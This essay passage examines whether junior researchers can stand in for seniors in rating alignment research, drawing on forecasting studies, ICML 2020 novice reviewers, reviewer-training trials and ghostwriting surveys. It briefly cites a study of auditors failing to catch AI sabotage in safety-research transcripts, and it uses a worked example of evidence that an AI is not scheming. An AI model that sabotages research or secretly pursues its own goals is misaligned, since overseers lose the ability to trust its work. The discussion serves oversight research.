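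The participants predicted which features of an academic paper, such as the estimated share of female authors, would be associated with a discussion of racial or gender inequality in its title and abstract. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement with the data and 0 meant no better than random. On the simpler questions, about single features, seniors and students did about equally well. The harder questions were about which pairs of features mattered in combination. For racial inequality, seniors averaged 0.205 on these and students 0.111, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.347).

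Specialist knowledge may have helped more than rank. On the hardest task, combinations of features for gender inequality, participants who had published on inequality scored 0.118 and the others scored −0.042, a significant difference (P = 0.038). Eleven of the 17 specialists were senior, so the effects of specialist knowledge and seniority are hard to separate. Li and colleagues made several comparisons and regard the pattern as exploratory. At most, it suggests that expertise matters more when a prediction is difficult.

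Specialists in AI have not done well on a similar task. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) had five researchers with relevant backgrounds judge each of 45 pairs of research ideas on five topics, including alignment. Of the researchers, 68% had published on their assigned topic. Their majority vote picked the more successful idea in 48.9% of pairs, which is about chance. Accuracy rose only to 60% when using the most accurate researcher on each topic, selected after the answers were known. An AI system trained for the task reached 64.4%.

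With 45 pairs, the margin of error on the majority vote is about 15 percentage points either way, so the researchers may have had some skill. The result also doesn't separate professors from students. But it is hard to reconcile with specialists being much better at predicting what will work. In AI safety, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers predicted the results of six experiments poorly, even though they included the people running those experiments.

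### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith offers another way to decide where human judgement deserves trust, based on how people check research. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a score, such as the rate at which a model gives honest answers. In "normal science", they also have to interpret experiments and decide what to try next, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. Much interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is normal science. Formal methods, such as mathematical proof, are a second way to check research. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people can only think and argue.

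Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of evaluating normal science but a weak record on conceptual questions, because disagreements in philosophy, futurism and politics last so long. If this is right, a senior researcher's opinion of an interpretability experiment deserves more trust than the same person's opinion of a threat model. This is a problem for an organiser who hoped to give juniors the experiments and save seniors for the conceptual questions. But untrained raters may be even less useful. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if somebody split the task into small parts.

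Some readers of the essay object that normal science depends on conceptual judgement too. In one of their examples, two methods are used to measure how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, and one gives about 1 millisecond while the other gives about 10. Repeating the experiments will only confirm both numbers, so somebody has to suspect that one method measures something else, perhaps how fast the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Alignment experiments may well contain similar mistakes.

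Carlsmith replies that the categories depend on how people can check an idea, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it would not count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

The reply works for ideas that somebody has already proposed, but less well for omissions. Others can investigate a rater's claim that a study measures the wrong thing, but no single experiment can confirm a claim that nothing is missing. The best reason to want a senior's opinion of an apparently sound study may be that a junior's failure to find a conceptual problem is weaker evidence than a senior's that none exists.

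Other readers would drop the three categories and ask only how easy a claim is to verify. Carlsmith accepts that this is what ultimately matters, but thinks experiments and formal methods explain much of why some claims are easier to verify than others. For assigning raters, asking about ease of verification is often more practical, because one paper can contain a bug that anyone could confirm and a conclusion that nobody can test.

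### Flawed judgement at every level of seniority

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even the best human judges are systematically wrong on some important tasks. They contrast fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write exact rules for deciding. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because human judges tend to make the same errors.

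One of these judgements is deciding what a proxy reveals about a future system. Another is combining many pieces of evidence into an overall estimate of whether a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest an AI system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). The papers may all rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave, so they may not be ten separate reasons for confidence.

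Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper reports a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming system would have produced the same results as a safe one. The odds against scheming are then only

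1 ÷ (0.9 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 9.9 to 1,

and the probability of scheming is about 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it. Every paper could be competently done, and ten reviewers who each checked one of them might find nothing wrong.

Other sciences have survived bad judgement because later work corrected it. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Correction has been less effective in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, an error might be discovered only after a company has released a dangerous system. Senior researchers, like new ones, would then lack Kahneman and Klein's second condition for expert intuition, which is enough practice and feedback to learn from.

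The argument is persuasive about the danger, but it gives no estimate of how often senior alignment researchers are wrong and no reason to expect juniors to do better. Its historical examples are famous mistakes, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary expert judgement is right. The argument does undermine the assumption that a senior panel's verdict is the correct answer against which to score everyone else, especially when the seniors disagree.

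Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems and human teams on completed research whose results are already known. An organiser could adapt this by giving seniors and juniors the plans of finished but unpublished alignment experiments, asking them to predict the results, and comparing their predictions. This would provide some of the missing evidence about how well each group judges experiments, but not about how well they judge proxies for systems that nobody has built.

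### A working division of judgements

The last column below is an inference from this evidence, and nobody has tested these assignments on alignment research.

| Judgement | Evidence about who judges it well | Reasonable choice of rater |
|---|---|---|
| Is the code correct? | Tests give fast feedback, so people can learn this skill early in their careers. Direct comparisons of juniors and seniors on alignment code are lacking. | A junior who runs the code and writes new tests |
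| Are the statistics sound? | Seniority is a poor safeguard. Expert statisticians chose bad sample sizes by intuition, and very few students or academics reported a deliberate error. | Anyone with statistical training who redoes the calculations |
| Is the proxy valid? | Nobody has a track record on systems that do not exist yet. Seniors may remember how similar proxies failed. | Seniors from more than one school, who give written reasons |
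| Is the result important? | Feedback is slow and partly self-fulfilling. Specialists could not reliably predict even which ideas would work, and some disagreements are about values. | Several seniors with different views, after a junior has searched for earlier work |
| Is the evidence independent? | No study compares seniors with juniors on this, and there is reason to expect systematic errors from both. | A junior to list the assumptions, models and data that the studies share, and a senior to judge how much the overlap matters |

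## Selecting and training junior raters

Giving juniors the code, the calculations and the search for earlier work helps only if an organiser can find juniors who do these jobs well. Journal records suggest that organisers can't identify them by academic rank. An organiser can instead try people out and keep the best, or train whoever is willing. The main evidence about trying people out comes from one conference, ICML 2020. Training has been studied for longer, and most of the results are discouraging.

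### Auditions at ICML 2020

Stelmakh and colleagues first ran a small mock conference with 19 unpublished machine-learning papers. They emailed master's and early PhD students at five American universities, including MIT and Stanford, and offered a place as an ICML reviewer to anyone who reviewed one paper well. Volunteers did not need any publications. Of the 200 people who volunteered, 187 chose papers they wanted to read and 134 submitted a review.

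The organisers removed the scores from these reviews and judged only the text. For 14 of the papers, the authors rated the reviews they had received. The research team read the reviews of 17 papers, and an outside expert covered the other two. None of these readers knew how experienced the students were. The organisers invited the 52 students whose reviews had impressed everyone who read them, and all accepted.

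At the real conference, each novice was an extra, fourth reviewer on three papers. A senior researcher answered their questions and sent them examples, such as how to lead a discussion. Many of the novices' first drafts criticised the authors instead of the paper, and the mentors asked them to correct this. Mentoring all 52 novices took about half the work of one ICML meta-reviewer, who handled roughly 20 papers. Selecting the novices had taken one organiser another two to four days.

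| Average at ICML 2020 | Novices | Main pool |
|---|---|---|
| Review quality, as graded by meta-reviewers (1–3) | 2.26 | 2.08 |
| Length of review (characters) | 4,759 | 2,858 |
| Reviewers who met the first extended deadline with at least one review | 92% | 81% |
| Reviews updated after the authors replied | 61% | 43% |
| Own expertise, as stated by the reviewer (1–4) | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Own confidence, as stated by the reviewer (1–4) | 3.05 | 3.03 |

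All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in confidence. The novices considered themselves less expert than other reviewers but were about as confident in their reviews. An organiser who weighted scores by stated confidence would therefore have given the novices' scores about as much weight as those of other reviewers.

According to the organisers' summary, *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process*, 30% of the novices' reviews exceeded the meta-reviewers' expectations, compared with 14% of the main pool's. Together with the average grades, these figures imply that about 4% of the novices' reviews and 6% of the main pool's fell below expectations. The novices' higher average grade thus came mostly from having more reviews that exceeded expectations.

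### Other explanations for the novices' grades

Every novice had passed the audition and every novice was offered mentoring, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. A rough calculation shows how much selection would have had to do by itself. The main pool's grades have a standard deviation of about 0.44, so a lead of 0.18 is about 0.4 standard deviations. If an organiser picks the best 52 of 134 people on a test, and scores follow a bell curve, those 52 should later outperform the whole group by about

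0.99 × r standard deviations,

where r is the correlation between the test and a later review. Suppose the 134 students would on average have matched the main pool. Selection could then explain the whole lead only if r were about 0.4. That is a lot to expect from a single review, so something else probably helped.

Working conditions may partly explain the novices' lead. Novices had 3.0 papers each to review, compared with 5.4 for the main pool. They had asked to review 99% of the papers they received, compared with 88% for the others, and the papers were closer to their own research. This better match was partly due to novices volunteering for more papers, which made it easier to assign them suitable ones. Stelmakh and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the papers that novices had reviewed, and the novices still led by 2.26 to 2.11. Easier papers or more generous meta-reviewers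 therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the comparison doesn't control for workload or match.

The novices may also have done better because the task was new to them. At NeurIPS 2020, people reviewing for a major conference for the first time got higher grades than those who had done it before. If people try harder the first time, the novices' lead would shrink as they gained experience, much as grades fell over the years at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*.

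Meta-reviewers may also have mistaken the reviews' length for quality. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this at NeurIPS 2022. They padded ten reviews with repeated summaries, section headings and text from the paper's own abstract, raising the average length from 268 words to 755. They showed 458 experienced reviewers and meta-reviewers either the original or the padded version of a review. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and 0.39 points higher among meta-reviewers alone.

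Relative to the range of each scale, that 0.39 is about 70% as large as the novices' lead at ICML. But Goldberg and colleagues nearly tripled the length of the reviews, while the novices' reviews were only two-thirds longer, and presumably not because of padding. Length bias therefore probably explains part of the lead but not all of it.

As in the journal studies, the most important limitation for a laboratory is that nobody checked whether the verdicts were correct. The organisers had discarded the scores before choosing the 52 novices. Stelmakh and colleagues warn that novices cannot entirely replace experienced reviewers. They suggest having juniors check technical details such as proofs and leaving seniors to judge a paper's likely impact.

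### Papers with a rejection on their record

The audition also included an experiment that the students did not know about. Half of them, chosen at random, received a copy with a small checklist on the first page stating that NeurIPS had rejected the paper the year before. The other copies did not mention a rejection.

*Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores that 133 students gave to papers. Students who read that a paper had been rejected scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than students who did not (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Among the four narrower criteria, the score for technical quality fell most, by 0.46 points out of five. The students' confidence did not change.

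An organiser who asks for another rating wants a fresh opinion. The students could reasonably treat a rejection as some evidence that a paper is weak, but a rater who partly copies the earlier verdict makes it count twice. If every junior sees the same label, their ratings share the resulting error. A laboratory could create the same problem by telling its raters that an earlier reader disliked a proposal or that a weaker model wrote it.

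The trial shows that an organiser should hide a paper's history until the rater has submitted a score. It included no senior researchers, so it does not show that juniors are more suggestible than seniors.

### Whether training works

*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review by Cochrane of ten randomised trials, covers research up to April 2022 and concludes that training may have little or no effect on review quality. In the largest trial, at the *BMJ*, trained reviewers scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In five smaller trials, trained reviewers' grades improved slightly less than untrained reviewers' grades. The best result for training is that trained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found slightly more planted errors. An earlier meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the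 quality of peer review*, also found no effect on quality, though results varied widely between its four trials.

Most of this training was brief or impersonal. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, tested personal mentoring at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They randomly assigned new reviewers to receive either the journal's usual written materials or those materials plus a mentor from the top 5% of its reviewers. For each of the newcomer's first three reviews, the mentor read the same manuscript and discussed the review with the newcomer by email or telephone. Over all their reviews, the 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 out of 5, and the 22 others averaged 3.4.

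The trial was small, and its confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.6, so a gain large enough for an editor to notice is still possible. The mentoring was also light, averaging 2.6 contacts over the three reviews. But ICML's mentoring was light too, which suggests that mentoring contributed less to the novices' good grades than the audition and the easier working conditions did.

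In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) studied 78 American doctors who were still training in neurology. Each was supposed to review five papers over about a year, each containing ten planted errors. Half had a faculty mentor who discussed their reviews with them. The mentored doctors agreed more strongly at the end that they understood research methods better (3.69 out of 5, compared with 2.61), but neither their scores on a test of statistics and epidemiology nor their reviews were significantly better. Only 44 of the 78 reviewed the last paper, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The result still gives organisers good reason to distrust a course whose only evidence is that participants feel more capable.

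Two recent training programmes reported improvements, but neither had a control group. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* (Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues, 2024) found that the median score of 42 trainees rose from 26.6 to 31 on a scale from 10 to 54. The trainees reviewed the same manuscript both times, and the markers knew which review came first. Some of the clearest gains were in format, such as including a formal recommendation. This is worth teaching, but an organiser could also get recommendations by adding a box for them to the review form.

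*Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) is the stronger study. Eighty doctoral students in health research joined the study of an 18-week course with 12 hours each of lectures and workshops. In the workshops, an experienced editor or reviewer guided groups of about four students as they reviewed manuscripts under consideration at the *BMJ*. Each student also reviewed one manuscript alone before the course and a different one afterwards. Two *BMJ* editors graded both reviews without knowing which was which, and the average grade rose by 0.36 points out of five.

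Some of that gain could have come from practice or from other parts of the students' doctoral training. Even after the course, Rohmann and colleagues could not show that the students' reviews were about as good as those of the journal's real reviewers. The course also takes a lot of mentors' time. A mentor who spends 12 hours with four students spends three hours on each, not counting preparation or lectures. Houry and colleagues suspect that people only learn to review from prompt, detailed feedback that no journal has the resources to give. *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review* (2026) proposes that a language model could provide this feedback by commenting on each draft and leading reviewers towards a certificate. The method has not yet been tested, and a certificate for finishing a course would not show that a reviewer's judgment had improved.

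Narrow training has done better. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed some public health professors an 11-minute video about the nine-point scale that the US National Institutes of Health uses for grant proposals. All the professors then matched four short descriptions, such as "strong but with numerous minor weaknesses", to numbers on the scale. Those who had seen the video got 74% right and the others 35%. Experienced reviewers needed the video as much as novices did. Nobody in the study read a real proposal, so it shows only that people can quickly learn what the numbers mean. The video is short enough that it is still worth showing to raters in a laboratory that pools scores from many of them.

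### A training programme without an audition

The 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) trained junior reviewers for a shadow committee and accepted everyone who finished. The committee reviewed real submissions but had no influence on the conference's decisions. *The ICSE 2026 Shadow PC* (Kästner, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. Participants first reviewed two practice papers, one that an earlier ICSE had accepted and one rejected paper to which the organisers had added further problems. They revised their reviews with a checklist, discussed them in a video meeting, and later criticised each other's work. Of the 183 people who started, 102 finished. Forty left during the practice stage because they did not hand in their reviews, not because the reviews were bad.

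Participants and authors liked the programme, but the juniors' group recommendations were almost unrelated to the conference's decisions. The juniors wanted to reject 68% of the papers that the conference rejected and 67% (six of nine) of those it accepted. Of the 16 papers they wanted to accept, the conference accepted two and rejected 13.

Nine accepted papers are too few for a firm conclusion, and two committees of senior researchers might also have disagreed considerably. Kästner and colleagues consider the match reasonable. But although the junior raters had completed months of training and most authors found them helpful, the figures provide no evidence that they could replace the main committee in deciding which papers to accept.

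### The case for choosing raters by a work sample

In an audition, or work sample, candidates do a small piece of the job and an organiser chooses among them based on the results. ICML normally required people who volunteered to review to have published at least two papers at leading venues and reviewed for at least one leading conference. Of the 134 students who completed its audition, 13% met both requirements, as did 12% of the 52 whom the organisers chose. The usual rule would have excluded about 46 of the 52 without raising the quality of those admitted. Nearly all of the students came from five leading universities, though, so credentials might matter more in a more varied group.

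A work sample also shows whether people will submit their reviews, which a CV cannot. More than a quarter of the students who received a paper at ICML never sent a review.

The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has reported how well a person's audition predicts that person's later work. The 82 students whom ICML did not choose might have done just as well. A single review is also a noisy measurement. When Goldberg and colleagues had several people evaluate the same reviews, they disagreed 28% to 32% of the time. An organiser can reduce the noise by asking for more than one. If a candidate's marks on any two items have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average over k items is

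kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.3, one item gives a reliability of 0.3 and four items give 0.63. Beyond that, each extra item adds less.

It also matters who marks the reviews. Authors know their own work best, but they prefer praise. At NeurIPS 2022, they rated reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower out of seven than reviews that recommended acceptance, even after Goldberg and colleagues allowed for differences in quality. Removing the scores, as ICML did, may not fully solve this, because the text still reveals what the reviewer thought. ICML chose 47% of the students who had not read about an earlier rejection, but only 31% of those who had, who were harsher. That difference could be chance, but it would also fit with markers favouring kind reviews. A laboratory that selects raters this way could end up with a panel that praises too readily.

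### A procedure for alignment research

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. It adapts ICML's audition for a laboratory that needs scores as well as comments.

1. Collect about ten unpublished proposals or experiment reports from the subfield that the juniors will judge. Include some strong work and some with a serious flaw that the organiser knows about. Remove names, earlier verdicts and any sign of which model wrote what.
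2. Invite students without requiring publications, and promise regular work to those who do well.
3. Spend ten minutes explaining the rating scale, with examples and the correct score for each.
4. Ask each candidate to judge four items. For each one, the candidate gives a score and describes the most serious problem in no more than 200 words, so that length cannot impress anyone.
5. Have two senior researchers mark the answers without seeing the candidates' CVs. They should mark the score separately from the explanation. Authors can point out factual mistakes but should not vote.
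6. Accept the best candidates and a few of the others at random. Comparing the two groups later will show whether the audition predicts anything. Give mentors to a random half, for the same reason.
7. Start the new raters on a few items about topics they know, and keep marking a sample of their work, because a good start does not guarantee good work later.

Marking the candidates' answers uses up senior time that the juniors are supposed to save. With 60 candidates and five minutes for each answer, two seniors would spend a total of 40 hours marking. In that time, they could have rated 400 proposals themselves at the *TASTE* raters' pace of six minutes per proposal. Marking one answer from everybody first, and continuing only with the better half, would reduce the time to 25 hours, or 250 proposals. A workshop with fifty submissions should therefore have its senior researchers read them,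 but testing candidates can be worthwhile for a laboratory that needs thousands of ratings.

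## Sharing a review between junior and senior: co-reviewing and ghostwriting

Many juniors start reviewing without a trial review or a course, when a senior researcher whom a journal has invited to review a paper passes the manuscript to a student or postdoc. If the two work on it together, they are co-reviewing. If the senior submits the junior's work without telling the editors who did it, the junior has ghostwritten the review. Junior raters therefore already stand in for senior experts in ordinary peer review, often without anyone else knowing.

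### How often juniors write seniors' reviews

Almost nobody had studied the practice before McDowell, Knutsen and colleagues (2019) tried to measure it in *Co-reviewing and ghostwriting by early-career researchers in the peer review of manuscripts*. Their literature search found 1,952 articles. Only 36 dealt with early-career researchers' role in peer review, and only one of those, an editorial, acknowledged ghostwriting.

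They then surveyed 498 researchers online in August and September 2018. About three quarters worked in the United States, a similar share were life scientists, and 63% were postdocs. Of the 498, 73% had contributed ideas or text to a review that a journal had requested from somebody else. These people chose every description that matched something they had done:

| What the co-reviewer did | Share who had done this |
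|---|---|
| Read the paper and gave the supervisor short comments | 40% |
| Wrote a full report for the supervisor and had no further involvement | 47% |
| Wrote the report, which the supervisor edited and submitted under the supervisor's name alone | 44% |
| Wrote the report, which the supervisor edited and submitted under both names | 20% |
| Wrote the report and submitted it without the supervisor's name | 3% |

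McDowell and colleagues also asked respondents whether a supervisor had ever withheld their names from the editors. Of the 374 who answered, 46% knew that a supervisor had done so, and 32% did not know either way. McDowell and colleagues conclude that about half of respondents had ghostwritten, but few people who had never co-reviewed answered the question. The 171 who knew of a case make up 34% of the whole sample. The true share could be higher, because some of those who did not know had probably ghostwritten too.

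Seventeen percent of respondents said a supervisor had submitted their review without editing it, and another 35% did not know whether this had ever happened.

The sample probably overstates how common ghostwriting is. McDowell and colleagues recruited through Future of Research, a non-profit organisation that McDowell worked for. Its recruitment post, *Please help us by filling out, and sharing, this survey* (2018), described ghostwriting, which could attract people with a grievance about it. To check for this bias, the researchers asked more than 25 senior researchers to circulate a separate copy of the survey, but only 12 people responded, too few for a comparison. The survey is therefore good evidence that life-science postdocs are familiar with ghostwriting, but it doesn't reliably show how many have done it.

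No later survey seems to have repeated the count. *How to bring peer review ghostwriters out of the dark* (McDowell, Niziolek and Lijek, 2021) cites as support an international survey in which three quarters of 1,600 early-career researchers had experience of "responding to peer review". But responding may mean answering a reviewer's criticisms of one's own paper. A reader who had interviewed early-career researchers in the UK for six years commented on Feetham-Walker's *Ghost Writing Peer Reviews Should Be a Thing of the Past* (2023) that seniors asked them to help with such answers more often than with reviews. There is also no comparable count for machine learning or alignment, where conferences invite many students to review under their own names and seniors may have less reason to pass papers on.

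### Why editors do not learn the junior's name

In McDowell and colleagues' survey, 81% of respondents disagreed that ghostwriting was ethical, while 95% considered joint reviewing good training. The most common explanation for the missing names, given by 210 people, was that they had never discussed the matter with their supervisor. One respondent explained that "you don't want to piss off the boss." Only 171 respondents knew of a case, so some of the 210 must have been answering from suspicion.

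Among those who had discussed it, 43% heard that reviews do not have co-authors or that their own contribution was too small. Another 39% heard that the journal did not let juniors review, or that the supervisor had not obtained the journal's permission to share the manuscript.

Permission rules may encourage the secrecy they are meant to prevent. *Ethical guidelines for peer reviewers* (2017), from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, tells reviewers to ask the journal before involving anyone else and to name everyone who helped. It also says that if a student performs the review under a supervisor's guidance, the journal should list the student as the reviewer of record. But a professor who forgot to ask can only name the student by admitting to a breach of confidentiality. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Responsibilities in the Submission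 and Peer-Review Process* is less strict. It asks reviewers to acknowledge a trainee's help in their comments to the editor, and requires advance permission only for the use of AI.

Klebel, Reichmann and colleagues (2020), in *Peer review and preprint policies are unclear at most major journals*, examined 171 leading journals and found that about three quarters had no clear policy on whether reviewers may involve a colleague. They also report that 87 of the journals had an explicit policy on co-reviewing. Both figures can be right only if many of those policies leave that question open, for instance by requiring confidentiality without specifying whether a student counts as an outsider.

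Editors are more open to co-reviewing than these policies suggest. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* (Hamilton, Fraser and colleagues, 2020) reports clear views from 203 editors in five disciplines. Of these, 43% encouraged co-reviewing and another 34% said their journal accepted it, often if the reviewer disclosed it. One psychology editor who opposed it wrote that "we ask for the reviewer's expertise purposefully", and a laboratory that pays for a particular expert's judgement could make the same objection.

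Some publishers now make disclosure easy. At IOP Publishing, Feetham-Walker's employer, an invited reviewer can name a colleague, who then receives a formal invitation and equal credit. According to *Identity and integrity in peer review*, the open-access publisher F1000 always publishes the co-reviewer's name beside the invited reviewer's. McDowell, Niziolek and Lijek propose that every journal ask, "Who else contributed to this review with you?" Reviewers who worked alone would have to confirm it, so nobody could leave out a junior colleague by forgetting.

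### How ghostwriting blurs the evidence

Studies that compare senior and junior reviewers usually rely on the name attached to each review. Suppose seniors' own reviews would average d points better than juniors' reviews, and juniors secretly wrote a fraction g of the reviews that carry a senior's name. If the seniors changed nothing, a researcher would observe a difference of only

(1 − g) × d.

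If the true difference were 0.4 points and juniors ghostwrote 30% of the senior reviews, the observed difference would be 0.28 points. Ghostwriting of this kind shrinks a difference but can't reverse it. It could help explain why many studies found that seniority hardly mattered, but it can't by itself explain why younger reviewers did slightly better at several medical journals.

Nobody knows how large g is. McDowell and colleagues asked people whether they had *ever* ghostwritten a review, which gives the share of people who have done so, not the share of reviews that were ghostwritten. Most of the co-reviewers they surveyed had contributed to five reviews or fewer.

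If a senior improves a junior's draft, the review may be better than either would have written alone, and a comparison of junior and senior reviews would then exaggerate what seniors can do by themselves. Reviewers may also delegate more as their careers progress. Those whose grades slowly fell over 14 years at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* may have acquired trainees and begun to pass manuscripts to them. If so, grades fell partly because trainees were writing the reviews, but no study has checked this.

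McDowell, Niziolek and Lijek suggest that research on review quality may already include many undisclosed co-written reviews and so understate how useful co-reviewing is. That follows only if those reviews were good. Their direct evidence is a trial at journals owned by the publisher Elsevier. In 2019, McDowell and colleagues reported that editors in this trial did not rate co-written reviews as low quality. The 2021 article reports that the editors rated them highly, which is a stronger claim from the same source.

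This problem is less likely when ratings are made under observation. The safety researchers who judged proposals for *TASTE* had six minutes for each one, so they had little chance to pass the work to a student. The novices at ICML 2020 reviewed under their own names, although some of the experienced reviewers in the comparison group may have had undisclosed help.

Developers who train AI reviewers on past reviews also can't be sure who wrote them. If they treat every review under a professor's name as expert judgement, some of those reviews will actually be by second-year students. This may do little harm when a model is learning to write useful comments, since juniors often write them well. It does more harm when a developer uses the reviews as a benchmark and concludes that a model agrees with senior experts.

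Different people may also write a review's text and set its score. If a postdoc writes a favourable report and the professor lowers the score after glancing at the abstract, the report no longer explains the score. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to justify scores with reasons that did not determine them. When reviewers use AI without disclosing it, as some did at ICML 2026, the review has another hidden source.

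### A junior draft and a senior audit

Sharing the work openly takes the least senior time when the junior reads the paper and writes the review, and the senior checks it. The senior can catch more by reading the paper too, because a senior who reads only the draft review may notice a weak objection but has little chance of noticing a missing one.

In the earlier example, a junior checks 40 reports, flags seven of the ten flawed ones, and wrongly flags five of the 30 sound ones. A senior who makes no mistakes but audits only the 12 flagged reports will remove the five false alarms and miss the three flawed reports that the junior passed. If the senior also reads seven of the 28 unflagged reports, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the three is about 59%. At six minutes a report, reading these 19 reports takes just under two hours, compared with four hours for all 40.

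A senior who starts from a junior's draft also loses a fresh view of the paper. A draft that spends a page on sample size makes sample size seem like the main issue, even if the paper's real weakness is its choice of model. The student volunteers at ICML 2020 lowered their scores after reading that a conference had rejected the paper, and a confident draft may sway seniors just as easily. An organiser can reduce this risk by having the senior skim the paper and write down a provisional score before opening the junior's review.

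### Two separate judgements

*The value of joint peer review between early career researchers and supervisors* (Macarelli and Merkle, 2025) recommends that the junior and the supervisor each read the manuscript and draft a review alone, then meet about a week before a two-week deadline to compare and combine their drafts. A concern that both raised independently is more likely to be valid.

Separate drafts also help to estimate what both readers missed. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the junior finds a real problems, the senior finds b, and c problems appear on both lists, the estimated total is

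a × b ÷ c.

Suppose the junior finds 12 real problems across a batch of proposals, the senior finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The estimated total is 20, and together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The method assumes that one reader's chance of finding a problem doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious problems and miss the subtle ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher. The error is likely larger if the junior learned to review from that senior, which is a good reason to pair people from different research groups.

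This arrangement saves the senior no time. Macarelli and Merkle think a supervisor may need little more time with a capable junior than for a solo review, but will need extra time to explain things to a less experienced one. A laboratory short of senior hours could have juniors and seniors separately judge a random tenth of its papers, to learn how far to trust the juniors, and have seniors audit the juniors' work on the rest.

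Merging the drafts is also a problem when the purpose is to collect ratings. A junior who depends on the senior for a reference may give way in the discussion, and the final consensus will not show that they disagreed. Each person should therefore submit a score before the meeting, and the organiser should keep both scores.

EMBO, a European life-sciences organisation, has junior and senior reviewers write separate reports. Its editors aim to include one experienced postdoc among the three reviewers of a paper and encourage the reviewers to comment on each other's reports. More than 150 early-career reviewers have joined, and the editors judged the postdocs' reviews to be as good as those of seasoned referees. The postdocs had volunteered and had at least two years' experience after their doctorates, so this is better evidence about keen postdocs than about students. EMBO does not report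 whether the editors knew which reviews came from postdocs.

### A senior judgement of significance only

The junior could instead check the methods while the senior judges only whether the work matters. One group leader interviewed in *Transparency and training in peer review* says the group's postdocs are often closer to the technical side of the work. This division would also make the best use of seniors if they judge significance better than juniors do, though nobody has shown that they do.

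Its weakness is that a surprising result is important only if it is true, and a senior who has not examined the experiment must trust the junior on that point. There may also be questions that neither person checks. For a paper that reports a training method for making models more honest, the junior might confirm that the code runs and the statistics are correct, and the senior might agree that honesty is important, without either asking whether the test measures honesty or only a habit of saying "I'm not sure". In alignment research, that may be the most important question about the paper, so the organiser has to assign it to somebody by name. The senior should also read the methods section and not only the junior's summary of it.

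### What to record

Whichever arrangement a laboratory chooses, later users of the ratings need to know who did what. A contribution record for each rating could contain five items:

- who read the whole paper, who read part of it, and who read only the draft review
- who wrote the comments, and with which AI tools
- the score that each person gave before seeing the other's, and who set the final score
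- which problems the senior added or removed, separately from changes of wording
- how many minutes each person spent

The senior's changes to the junior's scores are the most informative item and the easiest to misread. If a senior leaves 95 of 100 junior scores alone, the junior may be excellent or the senior may not be reading the papers. The minutes the senior spent can help distinguish the two, but comparing scores on papers that both people scored separately is a better check. If the senior agrees with the junior on 95% of audited papers but on only 70% of the separately scored ones, much of the apparent agreement is deference to the junior's draft.

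A developer could also use the record to choose training data for an AI reviewer, for example by keeping all the comments but only the scores that a senior set after reading the whole paper. A researcher comparing juniors with seniors could leave out every rating that both had worked on.

People will fill in the record honestly only if they lose nothing by doing so. Journals that required permission in advance gave professors a reason to hide their students' work. A laboratory should therefore allow delegation by default and ask about it on every form. It should also pay the same total fee whether or not a junior took part, because a senior who expects to lose money by crediting a student's draft is likely to leave the student out.

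## Splitting an evaluation into parts that junior raters can judge

An organiser can split an evaluation in two by having a junior check a paper's methods and a senior judge its importance. They can also go much further and replace "is this good research?" with dozens of small questions, each assigned to somebody able to answer it. Researchers call this decomposition. It could save a lot of senior time, because many of the small questions don't require a senior. But somebody has to choose the questions and decide how to combine the answers into an overall judgement.

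### How a split evaluation works

An organiser splits the evaluation into narrower questions and keeps splitting those until a rater can answer each one fairly quickly. Raters answer the questions at the bottom of the resulting tree, and a person or a fixed rule combines their answers, level by level, into an overall verdict.

Factored cognition is a more ambitious version of the same idea. The hypothesis is that people can solve hard intellectual problems by dividing them into pieces that each person can work on without knowing about the rest. If that were true of research evaluation, a large group of juniors could judge a paper that none of them understood as a whole.

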